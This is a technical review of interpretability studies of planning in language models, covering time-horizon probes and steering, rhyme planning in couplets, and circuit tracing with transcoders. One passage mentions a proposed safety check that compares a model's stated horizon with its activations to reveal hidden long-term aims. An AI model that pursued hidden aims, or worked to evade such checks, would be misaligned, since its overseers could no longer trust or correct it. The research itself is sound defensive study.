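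The patching experiment does involve a preference. The model plays the head of a household and chooses between, for example, 20,000 dollars in six months and 500,000 dollars in ten years. Some prompts also state a time horizon. The researchers used 71 pairs of these prompts and patched the attention output and the MLP output of each layer in both directions. Corrupting the attention output of layer 24 removed about 56 per cent of the difference between the two prompts, more than corrupting any other attention or MLP output. The attention output of layer 21 had the next largest effect, followed by the MLP outputs of layers 35 and 31.

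Gradient-based attribution also singled out attention layer 24, both on these prompts and on shorter ones without amounts of money. On the shorter prompts, the effect was spread over many components, each accounting for less than 1 per cent of the total. Finding the same layer with two methods and two kinds of prompt is good evidence that it matters for these answers.

The contribution of attention layer 24 is less clear. It was also the most influential attention layer when the model classified goals, such as cooking dinner for the family or becoming a top chef, as short-term or long-term, a task that involves no preference. Rios-Sialer's team accept that the tasks may share a representation of time or merely a step that reads out a decision. They also found that a probe on much the same layers could detect whether a chain of mathematical reasoning contained an error, with about 95 per cent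 accuracy. Patching a two-way choice unrelated to time, such as which of two animals is larger, would help to distinguish between the two explanations. If layer 24 had just as much influence there, it would be a general site for choosing answers.

The researchers also plotted activations at the four tokens between the user's message and the model's reply. At the first of these tokens, the activations were ordered by horizon but did not separate by the option the model would choose. By the fourth token, "assistant", they did, which looks like a decision made just before the model starts to write. However, the options were already separate in the early layers at that token. Attention in those layers can read only what early layers have computed at previous tokens, so a choice worked out around layer 24 could not have produced this early separation. The plots may therefore partly show features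 of the prompt that correlate with each choice.

### The best layer to read and the best layer to steer

Rios-Sialer and colleagues added the layer-26 probe's direction to the residual stream at other layers. Their score was how much more probable the long-term completion was than the short-term one, on a logarithmic scale. Without steering, the score was 0.17.

| Layer | Strength 20 | Strength 50 |
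|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.72 | 1.30 |
| 20 | 0.69 | 1.27 |
| 21 | 0.72 | 1.39 |
| 22 | 0.68 | 1.39 |
| 23 | 0.56 | 1.14 |
| 24 | 0.51 | 1.01 |
| 25 | 0.46 | 0.87 |
| 26 | 0.40 | not tested |

The best result was at layer 22, where the score rose by 1.22. This multiplies the odds of the long-term completion by e^1.22, or about 3.4. If only these two completions were possible, the probability of the long-term one would rise from roughly 54 to 80 per cent.

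Steering also changed longer answers. On 13 open-ended questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the model's advice from −10 (short-term) to +10 (long-term). At strength 50, steering at layers 19 to 22 moved the average rating up by 2.2 to 2.7 points or down by 2.9 to 5.7, depending on the sign of the vector. At layer 26, the two signs moved it by 1.0 and 0.1 points. The ratings depended partly on words associated with each time scale, so some of the shift may be in vocabulary. The output became incoherent at strength 60, so the usable range is narrow.

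The researchers describe the gap between layer 26 and layers 19 to 22 as a dissociation between probing and steering. In their explanation, the model is still computing its preference at layer 19 and has finished by layer 26, when the result is easy to probe but hard to steer. This is consistent with the patching results, in which the most influential attention layers come before layer 26.

There are also more mundane explanations. The sweep began at layer 19, which did about as well as any other layer, so the best range may start earlier. The vector always came from layer 26, and one from each layer's own probe might have worked better. Strength is also hard to compare across layers. Gupta and Shenk found that the average activation in the closely related Qwen3-4B grows about ninetyfold in length from the first layer to the last. The same vector is therefore a smaller relative change at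 layer 26 than at layer 19, and would probably have less effect there even if both layers used the direction equally. Repeating the sweep with vectors scaled to each layer's activations would show how much of the gap remains.

### A deadline the model does not respect

Rios-Sialer's team separately tested whether the model uses a time horizon sensibly, without any intervention. The model chose between 20,000 dollars in six months and a larger sum in ten years, and the prompt asked for the option with the greatest benefit within a stated horizon. If that horizon is one, two or five years, only the six-month option pays out in time. The team asked every question twice, swapping the order of the options the second time.

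| Stated horizon | Chose the ten-year option | Same choice in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 92% |
| 6 months | 0% | 100% |
| 1 year | 47% | 6% |
| 2 years | 50% | 0% |
| 5 years | 53% | 6% |
| 10 years | 100% | 100% |

When the horizon matched one of the two payment dates, the model chose correctly every time. When it fell between them, the model almost always picked whichever option came first, and the size of the later reward made hardly any difference. The model failed to use available information, since its activations for the same kind of prompt are ordered by horizon from seconds to centuries.

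Several larger models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, always chose the option that paid in time. But passing the test doesn't require much reasoning, since Claude's answers also fit a simple rule of taking the earlier payment whenever the horizon is under ten years.

How strongly a model prefers earlier rewards depends on how researchers measure it. A standard formula values a reward A after D days at A / (1 + kD), so a higher k means that value falls faster with delay. On a 27-question test designed for people, Qwen3-4B had a k of 0.0025, compared with 0.013 for a human control group. At those rates, 100 dollars in 100 days is worth 80 dollars today for the model and 43 for the people. But when the researchers varied the later reward until the model's choice switched, the median k was 0.018, which makes the same reward worth 36 dollars.

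### From a time scale to a plan

Most of this evidence concerns recognising a time scale or preferring an option. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* comes closest to planning. It studies the larger Qwen3-32B, and also uses linear probes to find a direction, which is then added to the residual stream. Steering could strongly raise or lower how large a later payment had to be before the model preferred it to a sooner one, although these monetary choices were unlike the examples used to train the probes. Moderate steering also improved a planning-related score on TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which models write itineraries that must satisfy constraints such as a budget.

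The TravelPlanner result is interesting because an itinerary is a plan in the ordinary sense, but a better score does not necessarily mean that the model planned over a longer horizon. A trip of a few days has no obvious need for a horizon of years, and steering might have made the model more thorough in general or more likely to check the constraints. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to compare the steering vector with others that have a similar effect on length and style, and see which errors disappear with each.

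Steering can change a model's preference for later rewards without changing how it plans. A model steered towards the ten-year investment picks a different option from a list, but it does not need to write anything beforehand that prepares for that choice. A model can also recognise a long time horizon without changing its plan.

*What is temporal awareness?*, an introduction to a research project on the subject, suggests a safety check that compares the horizon a model states with the one its activations imply, because a mismatch could reveal hidden long-term aims. The probes described here were trained on labels taken from the model's input text, so they have not been shown to detect an aim the text leaves out. The same introduction warns that apparent planning can be a "mirage". In one code-writing test, a function's name and inputs predicted the outcome as well as the model's activations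 did.

An experiment that connected the three behaviours would need a task in which the horizon changes the early steps of a plan. Suppose a clinic wants reliable scanners. If the horizon is one month, it should hire an outside engineer. If the horizon is ten years, it might do better to build its own repair team, which would have to start with training staff. Researchers could give a model both versions, copy the activations at the horizon's tokens from the ten-year run into the one-month run, and let the model write the whole plan.

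If the patched model's output gives the horizon as ten years but still recommends hiring the engineer, the patch has changed only the horizon that the model identifies. If the output recommends a repair team but leaves out training, the patch has changed the model's preference. If it puts training before the repair team, the horizon has affected the plan. A second patch could then restore the original representation of the goal, hiring the engineer, while keeping the new horizon. If the training step disappears, the horizon was acting through the goal, which is the backward planning that Hanna and Ameisen's definition requires.

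The experiment would need the usual controls, including a donor prompt that implies ten years in different words and another that changes the tone but not the horizon. The model would also have to handle the unpatched versions correctly regardless of the order of the options, which Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 probably would not do.

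## Rhyme: a case followed from probe to attention heads

A rhyming couplet is easier to study than a time horizon, because the rhyme is tied to a particular word in the output. If the first line is "She felt a sudden sense of fright", the second has to end in a word like "night" or "light", so its last word is constrained before the line begins. Researchers know roughly where the rhyme will appear and can check it with a pronouncing dictionary. They can also change the rhyme by replacing "fright" with "fear", which barely alters the meaning. The rhyme scheme doesn't constrain the earlier words in the second line, so any preparation for the rhyme should be visible there.

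The drawback is that the rhyme word, "fright", stays in the prompt while the model writes the second line. A model could write most of that line without planning the rhyme, then attend to "fright" at the end and choose a word that fits. Lindsey and colleagues call this improvisation. They concluded that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans instead, because features for candidate rhymes are active at the line break and changing those features there changes the second line.

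Two studies from 2026 looked for the same behaviour in open models and reached different conclusions. Ma and Rui found that only one of 14 models relies on the line break. Maar and colleagues tested 23 models and concluded that implicit planning is universal among them, starting at 1 billion parameters.

### Reading the rhyme at the line break

Ma and Rui trained separate probes for each layer and position to predict the last word of the line the model went on to write. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, probes at the first line's rhyme word and the line break were much more accurate than probes at the first tokens of the second line. Distance can't explain this, because the second line's tokens are closer to the predicted word. In ordinary text, accuracy fell steadily with distance, and the probes failed at eight tokens, the average distance from the line break to the predicted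 rhyme.

To compare models, Ma and Rui measured how much more accurate the probe was at the line break than at the next token, using the layer where this gap was largest. In Gemma-3, the gap grew from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion one. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, the gap was indistinguishable from zero in models of up to 8 billion parameters and clearly positive in the largest.

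Some of this growth may have other causes. Larger models usually have more layers, which gives more chances for a large gap to appear. They also rhyme more reliably. If a small model ends its line with a word that doesn't rhyme, a probe that decodes the rhyme perfectly will still predict the wrong word. Testing only on couplets that rhyme would show how much of the growth remains without these failed rhymes.

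Ma and Rui also point out that attention at the line break may copy information about the rhyme word's sound there without any later component using it. The circuit sharing that Rofin and colleagues describe could cause this if a head that attends to the first line's rhyme word from near the end of the second line also attends to it from the line break.

### Changing the rhyme

For patching, Ma and Rui used five pairs of prompts, with the two prompts in each pair differing only in the rhyme word: doom and dread, bliss and joy, dark and night, grief and pain, fright and fear. The prompts listed in their appendix include the opening of the second line, such as "and hoped that". When they copied an activation from the "fear" prompt into the "fright" prompt, a successful patch made the model continue with "someone would appear".

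In Gemma-3-27B, patching the rhyme word worked in the early layers but lost most of its effect around layer 30. At about the same depth, patching the line break started to work, and at layer 33 it gave the donor's rhyme in 63 per cent of lines. Ma and Rui call this shift a "representational handoff". In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the rhyme word worked, but patching the line break had almost no effect at any layer.

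They also replaced the activations at all layers of one position together. The table gives the percentage of lines that took the donor's rhyme.

| Model | Rhyme word patched | Line break patched |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1 | 7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15 | 2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42 | 7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53 | 2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 63 | 7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 37 | 1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 78 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
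| **Gemma-3-27B** | **85** | **67** |
| Llama-3 1B | 59 | 2 |
| Llama-3 3B | 87 | 0 |
| Llama-3 8B | 79 | 0 |
| Llama-3 70B | 75 | 2 |

The table gives no unpatched rate for comparison, so the models with rates of 7 per cent may be producing the donor's rhyme by chance.

The two rates for Gemma-3-27B add up to 152 per cent, more than the 100 per cent maximum if the rhyme word and the line break held separate copies that competed to set the rhyme. Presumably the line break gets its information from the rhyme word, so patching the rhyme word at every layer changes both. Patching only the line break leaves the original rhyme word available to later tokens, which may be why a third of the lines did not switch.

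In two controls, replacing the activation at the rhyme word with a zero vector or with an activation from a sentence about the weather almost never produced the donor's rhyme. Patching the comma between the rhyme word and the line break in Gemma-3-27B also had almost no effect. Ma and Rui repeated the comparison with steering vectors for ten rhyme sounds. Steering at the line break produced the target rhyme in 85 to 95 per cent of Gemma-3-27B's lines across layers 30 to 40, but had no clear effect in the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models. The steering results are important support because the patching result depends on only five pairs of prompts. The steering rates may be higher because the added vector was one and a half times the normal difference between two rhymes.

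Size alone doesn't explain which models use the line break. Maar and colleagues found that steering at the line break also works well in Gemma-2-9B, a model Ma and Rui didn't test. It is smaller than several models where the line break has no effect. The separate comma token in Gemma-3 doesn't explain the difference either, since the smaller Gemma-3 models have the same tokeniser. Something else about the models' design or training must matter.

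In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tested the line break in the smaller Gemma-2-2B with pairs of four-line poems. The poems in each pair were identical up to the last word of the third line, which set the rhyme for the fourth. Jacopin replaced one poem's activations at the line break after the third line, at every layer, with those from the other poem, and let the model write the whole fourth line. The other poem's rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch, a difference that chance could explain. With or without the patch, the model kept to the original rhyme in only about 30 per cent of lines, so there were fewer rhymes to redirect than in Ma and Rui's larger models. Even so, the experiment could have detected a redirection rate of 1.4 per cent.

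A study can easily misidentify the planning site. An earlier paper, *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026), initially reported that Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.2 1B have a planning site like Claude's. A correction in July explained that the site was the last token of the prompt, immediately before the rhyme, and that the line break had no causal effect. An intervention that close to the output can change the next word directly, whether or not the model planned it.

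### Five heads that copy the rhyme

To find out how information about the rhyme reaches the line break in Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui first patched the output of one attention head at a time in layers 27 to 45. No single head had a measurable effect. They then ranked the heads by how strongly they attend from the line break to the rhyme word. Head 4 in layer 30 and heads 14 and 15 in layer 28 directed about 95 per cent or more of their attention to that word. The other two heads in the top five were head 5 in layer 30 and head 29 in layer 28.

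Patching only the top one, two or three heads had almost no effect, but patching all five produced the donor's rhyme in 46 per cent of lines. Apparently the model keeps the original rhyme if enough of the five heads still supply it, which would explain why testing heads one at a time found nothing.

Path patching was a stricter test because the heads' outputs reflected only the change at the rhyme word. Patching the five heads this way produced the donor's rhyme in 57 per cent of lines, which is 90 per cent of the rate from replacing the whole residual stream at the best layer. Patching random sets of heads or heads that attend to the comma had no effect. Patching MLP outputs at the line break also had no effect, so attention seems to carry the rhyme there.

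The number five is less certain than the general finding. With five to nine heads, the rate varied between 44 and 57 per cent, which is not much variation for an experiment with five prompt pairs. It then fell to 47 per cent with ten heads and 32 per cent with fifteen. Ma and Rui chose the set with the highest rate and measured its effect on the same pairs. Their interval for the share of the full effect extends past 100 per cent. They suggest using more couplets, which would also show whether different rhymes depend on different heads.

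These heads write the rhyme at the line break, but Ma and Rui did not look for the components that read it. Maar and colleagues looked for them in Gemma-2-9B. They steered the model at the line break in layer 27 and looked for places in the second line where the next word changed. For example, after a first line ending in "brick", the unsteered model wrote that a house stood for years "enduring every trick". When it was steered towards "-ain", "enduring sun and rain" became the more likely ending.

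Two heads, head 3 in layer 30 and head 15 in layer 31, accounted for most of the change. When the researchers removed the steering vector but restored these heads' outputs from the steered run, 59 to 93 per cent of the effect on the logit difference returned in the four couplets tested. The heads attend to both the rhyme word and the line break throughout the second line, but they substantially affect the next word only at certain points, usually towards the end. MLPs in layers 30 to 39 then turn the information into specific words. The two studies have therefore found the components that write the information in one model and those that read it in another, but neither has traced the full route in a single model.

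### Steering 23 models

Maar and colleagues wanted a test they could easily run on many models. They collected 105 first lines for each of ten rhyme sounds, such as "-ight" and "-ing", and used 85 from each set to compute that sound's average activations. The steering vector from one sound to another was the difference between their averages, multiplied by 1.5. They added it at a single token, either the rhyme word or the line break, at whichever layer worked best. They then sampled 50 versions of the second line for each of the 20 remaining first lines.

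In nearly every model, steered lines ended in the target sound about as often as ordinary lines ended in the correct one. The exceptions were the base versions (those without instruction tuning) of Gemma-3-1B and Llama 3.2 3B, where steering was much less effective. Steering at the rhyme word worked in all the models, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B. These results largely agree with Ma and Rui's.

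Steering also changed words before the rhyme. After a first line ending in "wing", Gemma-2-9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The two lines differ from the third word on, four words before the rhyme.

To test whether such changes prepare for the rhyme, the researchers deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the same model supply a new last word. If "bathed in a golden" leads naturally to "light", the model should often produce an "-ight" word even though nothing in the prompt now calls for a rhyme. In all the models, the new word had the original rhyme sound more often than chance, which the researchers estimated from how often the other nine sounds appeared. Lines written under steering led to the target sound about as often as ordinary lines led to theirs. This is the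 main evidence for backward planning in couplets.

The regeneration test has two weaknesses. A first line that ends in "night" may lead to a second line about darkness, which often ends in "light" because of its topic. Steering partly controls for this because the original first line stays in place, but an average over many "-ight" lines may also include subjects they share. The test also removes only the last word, so a model that prepared just one or two words in advance would pass. Deleting the last three or four words would show whether the preparation starts earlier.

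Hanna and Ameisen ran a similar test on Qwen-3 models and got a mostly negative result. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line made the larger models produce the new rhyme in about 40 per cent of lines. They then removed the last word from the original and steered second lines, and had the model complete both while they steered it towards the new rhyme. If the earlier words of the steered line had set up that rhyme, the model should have produced it more often there, but it was about equally likely in both. They concluded that the models plan forward but show little backward planning.

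Both results could be right. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, the first line and the steering are still in place, so the model can get the rhyme from them whatever the second line contains. Maar's team removed the first line and the steering, which makes slight preparation easier to detect. Most likely, some preparation exists, but the rhyme depends on it only weakly.

Jacopin reran the steering on three models and found that the steering vector was 29 times as long in Gemma-2-2B as in Llama 3.2 1B, so the same multiplier can have very different effects. But the rerun is a poor test of the main result from Maar's team, because Jacopin applied the vector about 80 per cent of the way through each network, and Maar's team found that steering the rhyme word typically works in lower layers.

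The claim about 1-billion-parameter models also rests on experiments with questions such as which organ a person sees with. Steering from "eye" towards "heart" made all 23 models write "an" less often and "a" more often before the noun. This avoids one problem with rhymes, because the prompt does not contain the noun that determines the article. However, each pair had one noun that takes "an" and one that takes "a", so the steering vector might have changed the article directly. Steering between two nouns that take the same article would be a useful control.

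### Whether looking back counts as planning

The studies disagree mainly about what an intervention at the rhyme word shows. Changing the activation at "fright" to one from "fear" has much the same effect as typing "fear" in the prompt. Any model that can rhyme should respond to this change, including one that uses the rhyme word only when it reaches the last word of the next line. If such a response counts as forward planning, then every model that can rhyme plans forward, and it is unsurprising that Maar and colleagues found that all their planning measures correlate with how well a model rhymes.

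Ma and Rui avoid this conclusion by treating the use of the rhyme word as conditioning on the prompt and looking for planning at the line break. But taken literally, their definition of a causally active planning site also covers the rhyme word, because replacing its activation redirects the rhyme in most of their models. The line break isn't clearly different from the rhyme word either, because its five heads copy information from two tokens earlier, and copying the sound "-ight" doesn't make it a plan.

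Activations at the line break would be better evidence of planning if they represented the particular word the model was going to write. Maar's team tested this by steering between "night" and "light", which rhyme. Steering at the line break changed the probability of a given word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma-2-9B and 50 in Gemma-3-27B. They tested only one first line, but the result suggests that the larger model represents more than the rhyme sound at the line break. This result is arguably better evidence of planning than the change of location.

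A model can also prepare for a rhyme without storing a plan at the line break. The two heads in Gemma-2-9B attend to the first line at every token, and their output can favour "sun" over "every" because "sun and rain" leads to the right sound. *axes of planning in llms partial lit review*, a forum post about the different meanings of "planning", distinguishes planning done once from planning redone at every step. Gemma-2-9B seems closer to the second kind, at least for rhymes.

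Hanna and Ameisen's backward condition is therefore the most reasonable standard. Looking back should count as part of planning if it changes the words leading up to the rhyme, but not if it only determines the rhyme itself. By this standard, Ma and Rui's experiments locate the rhyme information but don't show that the model plans, because they measured only the last word and their prompts supplied the opening of the line. Maar's team have evidence of planning over a few words, but not of a 1-billion-parameter model composing a whole line towards a chosen ending.

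### A copy that is overridden

Models may use the line break even though interventions there failed. In both Ma and Rui's and Jacopin's experiments, the original rhyme word stayed visible. While writing the second line, the model could therefore attend to both a line break that indicated "fear" and a rhyme word that was still "fright". If the model gives more weight to the rhyme word, it will keep the original rhyme even if it normally uses both.

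In Ma and Rui's experiments on Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the rhyme word in later layers still changed the rhyme, even though the line break presumably already held a copy of the original sound. The rhyme word therefore dominates when the two conflict. These results don't show whether the model would use the line break if it were the only source.

Maar and colleagues came close to testing this in Gemma-3-27B by blocking attention to the rhyme word, the line break, or both. The model could no longer rhyme well when they blocked both, but it still planned well when they blocked only one. For the model to plan well with only the rhyme word blocked, the line break must still have been able to attend to that word. Either position is therefore enough on its own, even in the model where patching the line break works best. Regeneration scores were highest with nothing blocked, so both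 positions probably contribute to planning the line.

The deciding experiment would combine blocking with patching in models where patching the line break alone has no effect. Researchers would let the line break attend to the rhyme word as usual, but prevent every token of the second line from doing so.

| Rhyme word visible to second line | Line break | Result if the model can use the line break | Result if it cannot |
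|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | From donor | Original rhyme, if the rhyme word dominates | Original rhyme |
| No | Original | Original rhyme | No reliable rhyme |
| No | From donor | Donor's rhyme | No reliable rhyme |

Both hypotheses predict the same result for the first row, the experiment Ma and Rui have already done, but the other two rows can distinguish them. In Gemma-3, the researchers would also have to block the comma, which might hold a third copy. Blocking an unrelated word from the first line would show whether the block itself disrupts the model's writing.

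The donor's rhyme appearing in the third row would show that the model can use the line break, but perhaps only as a backup when the rhyme word is missing. To test whether the model normally uses it, researchers could leave the rhyme word visible, patch the line break, and record the scores of "night" and "appear" just before the last word. If the line break normally contributes, the score of "appear" should rise relative to that of "night", even if the model still writes "night".

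To test planning as well, researchers would have to let the model write the whole second line itself. They could then delete the first line and progressively more of the second, and measure how many words before its end the second line starts to favour the rhyme. They would also need dozens of prompt pairs rather than five. If Llama-3.1-70B could not rhyme when the rhyme word was blocked, but its ordinary lines favoured the rhyme from the first few words, it would be planning by looking back at the rhyme word.

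## From a location to a mechanism: features that stand for planned words

Ma and Rui found that replacing the activation at the line break often changes the rhyme that Gemma-3-27B writes. But this replacement swaps thousands of numbers at once, and it doesn't show whether those numbers represent the sound "-ight", the word "night" or several candidate words, how the model computed them, or how later layers use them. To answer these questions, researchers break activations down into features with recognisable meanings and trace how the features affect one another.

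### What a transcoder does

Individual neurons are poor units for this work because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A transcoder is a separate network that researchers train to imitate an MLP with many more units, only a few of which are active at once. It takes the MLP's input h and computes

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

Each entry of z is the activation of one feature, and f is a function that sets most entries to zero. The transcoder then predicts the MLP's output:

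ŷ = W_dec z + b_dec

Transcoders are trained to predict the real output closely, with a penalty for having many active features. The ones Hanna and Ameisen used for Qwen-3 have 163,840 features per layer. Each feature reads along one direction (its row of W_enc) and writes along another (its column of W_dec).

A related tool, the sparse autoencoder, reconstructs an activation from itself, so it shows which concepts a site contains. A transcoder predicts what the MLP adds in response to an activation, which lets researchers follow an influence through the MLP. They label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the tokens whose scores it raises most.

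In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) use a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, so one feature can replace a chain of similar ones. On a prompt about capital cities, an ordinary transcoder gave a path of seven "Copenhagen" steps, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in the first layer. The shorter path is easier to read, but it may hide steps the model really takes.

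### From features to a circuit

To build a feature circuit for a prompt, researchers run the model, record its attention weights and the rescaling between layers, and hold both fixed at those values. They replace each MLP with its transcoder and add an error term, the difference between the transcoder's output and the MLP's. The steps between one feature and the next then involve only addition and multiplication by constants, so researchers can calculate exactly how much each feature contributes to another.

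Suppose a "rabbit" feature has an activation of 4 and writes along (0.5, 0), and a feature in a later layer at the same token reads along (0.6, 0.8). The "rabbit" feature contributes 4 × (0.5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8) = 1.2 to the second feature's input. If the second feature is instead at a later token, and an attention head carries the vector there with a weight of 0.5 and otherwise leaves it unchanged, the contribution is 0.6. These contributions are the edges of the graph.

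Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so researchers keep only the features that most influence the output. Ameisen's team typically removed 90 per cent of the features this way and lost about 20 per cent of the explained behaviour. They then grouped related features by hand.

The finished graph describes the model with its MLPs replaced, so researchers have to check it against the original model. To change a feature's activation, they edit z to z′ and add W_dec(z′ − z) to the MLP's output. This is a form of steering that uses a direction from the transcoder.

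### Assumptions and costs

Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph shows what information a head moves but not why the head attends to that token. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" promotes "Sally" as the next word, but not that the head attended to the name because it followed "Aunt" before. This gap is serious for rhymes, where attending to the right earlier word may be most of the mechanism. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to explain attention weights in terms of features too.

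Transcoders are also inaccurate. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, about 235 of which are active at a typical token, and its normalised reconstruction error is 21.7 per cent. In a smaller, 18-layer model, replacing the MLPs with transcoders, without error terms, preserved the most likely next token on only half of the test prompts. The prompts were harder than average because the researchers left out tokens that the model predicted with high confidence. Adding the error terms restores the output exactly, but it would do so for any transcoder, however bad, so the match is not evidence that the graph is right.

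A transcoder can predict the MLP outputs well while computing them differently. When Ameisen's team made the same change to the original model and to its replacement, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8) but diverged more with every further layer. Interventions on the original model are therefore essential. Lindsey and colleagues rely most on changes in what the model writes, because their way of changing features guarantees that some of the effects inside the network match the graph.

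Training the transcoder takes the most computing time. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a cross-layer transcoder would take about 210 hours on one H100 (a data-centre processor) for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and 3,844 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version. Researchers who use an existing transcoder need far less. Hanna and Ameisen ran their experiments in about a day on one newer processor, though they recommend three terabytes of disk space. People also have to interpret each graph, which takes a few hours even for a prompt of only tens of words, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025).

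The method is now more widely available through a free software library for open models, which Anthropic announced in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen list Gemma-2-2B, a small Llama model and Qwen3-4B among the models it supports.

### "Rabbit" and "habit" in Claude

Lindsey and colleagues had expected to find that Claude 3.5 Haiku improvised when writing rhymes. They gave it the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote the second, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

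In the graph for "rabbit", by contrast, features at "it" activate features for the rhyme sound, and these activate features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the second line begins. The "rabbit" features then promote the word at the end of the line. This answers most of the questions that a patch leaves open, since the graph shows which words are candidates at the line break, which sound features activate them and which output they affect. It doesn't explain why attention heads near the end of the line attend to the line break.

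The researchers then suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and injected a "green" feature from another poem, trying one token position at a time. "Green" became more likely as the last word only when they intervened at the line break. When they suppressed only "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit".

The more important test for backward planning is whether the planned word affects the words before the rhyme. In the graph for the word "like", the "rabbit" features promote features that are active before comparisons such as "like a". Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed this phrasing to one that suits "habit". The planned word therefore affects the wording that leads up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

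In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with that word in 70 per cent of cases. A poem about moonlight, for example, gained the phrase "the path of a lone white rabbit". Such lines are weaker evidence of backward planning than the "like" experiment, because the injected feature might make the model write about rabbits in general. One line that Lindsey's team lists among the successes ends in "hare", which suggests that the feature represents a topic as well as a word. Injecting features for related topics, such as hopping or fur, would show how much of the effect depends on the planned word itself.

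The team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either Claude doesn't always plan, or the transcoder has no feature for some of the words. The graphs alone don't show which explanation is correct.

### From "accountant" to "an"

Hanna and Ameisen tested a simpler kind of planning in Qwen-3 models, with prompts like "Someone who handles financial records is", which should lead to "an accountant". Claude 4 Sonnet generated the 458 descriptions, and the researchers checked them by hand and rewrote them where necessary. Of these, 105 were for nouns that take "an". The two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always wrote "a". Accuracy on the "an" nouns rose with model size and passed 80 per cent in the 14-billion-parameter model.

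In that model's circuits, "accountant" features are active at "is" and activate features that promote articles, which in turn raise the score of "an". To test this route, Hanna and Ameisen set the features for the planned noun to zero in prompts that a model had answered correctly. This made "an" less likely where it was the correct article. They also multiplied the features by five in prompts that a model had answered wrongly, which made "an" much more likely. Neither change had much effect on "a", presumably because the models write "a" by default. Amplifying random active features did not help.

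The fivefold amplification also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. When these models failed to write "an", far fewer features for the planned noun were active than when they succeeded. They seem to have the mechanism but often fail to activate it.

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether planning features affect the choice of article directly. "An" often comes before "accountant", so the direction that an "accountant" feature writes along might itself raise the score of "an". They changed the planning features while freezing all the others at their original values, which blocks indirect effects. Zeroing the planning features did less harm than it had without the freezing, and amplifying them lowered the probability of the right article as often as it raised it. Most of the effect must therefore pass through other features, as the circuit suggests.

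Another objection is that the model treats "an accountant" as a single expression, so writing "an" needs no planning. The researchers reply with a subtraction task, where the model has to write "is" before "1" and "are" before larger numbers. "Is 1" is a much less plausible single expression. The task also separates producing the right answer from preparing for it, since small models wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog", with the right number but the wrong verb.

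The increase in "an" after amplifying "accountant" doesn't rule out that any strongly active noun would have the same effect. Hanna and Ameisen ran a stricter test by swapping nouns in Chinese, where a noun determines the measure word before it, much as English has "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". In each of ten sentences, they replaced the features for the planned noun with those from another sentence. The measure word changed to match the new noun in about 20 per cent of cases in the smallest model and in up to 52 per cent in larger ones. Blocking indirect effects roughly halved these rates, so the direct route matters more here than it does for "an". The percentages are rough because the test used so few sentences.

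The mechanism also depends on context. When the researchers amplified the same noun features in the middle of children's stories, the models often wrote the noun but seldom put "a" or "an" before it. In Spanish, where the article depends on the noun's gender, the models had few features for planned nouns and the interventions had little effect.

### A rhyming circuit with little preparation

For couplets, Hanna and Ameisen found a different mechanism. Qwen-3-14B follows "Fury burns where calm once stayed" with "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". It shows little sign of a plan when it starts the second line. Near the end of that line, features that detect an approaching line ending become active and make attention heads attend to the end of the first line. The heads copy features for the sound "-ayed" from there, and these features make "laid" more likely.

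The researchers tested this account by changing the features that detect the approaching end. Amplifying them near the start of the line made all but the smallest model rhyme more than two tokens early, sometimes repeatedly, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". Suppressing them reduced rhyming to below 20 per cent in those models, on couplets that had all rhymed before. To check the role of attention, which the circuit can't explain, the researchers identified the five heads whose attention to the first line fell most under suppression. Redirecting only those heads' attention also reduced rhyming substantially, though by 20 to 30 percentage points less than suppressing the features did.

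In the test that found forward but little backward planning, Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line. They multiplied the original features by −3 and those for another rhyme by 7. In the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, this altered the words before the rhyme by more than random sampling does, but the new words did not make the new rhyme easier to reach. A change in the earlier words therefore does not necessarily mean that the model is preparing for the new rhyme.

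The results may differ from Claude's partly because the features in this experiment stand for sounds, often with one feature for the vowel and another for the final consonant. Many words end in "-ayed", so the model can prepare less for that sound than for a specific word like "rabbit". The rule for finding rhyme features also missed some of them, so part of the original rhyme may have remained.

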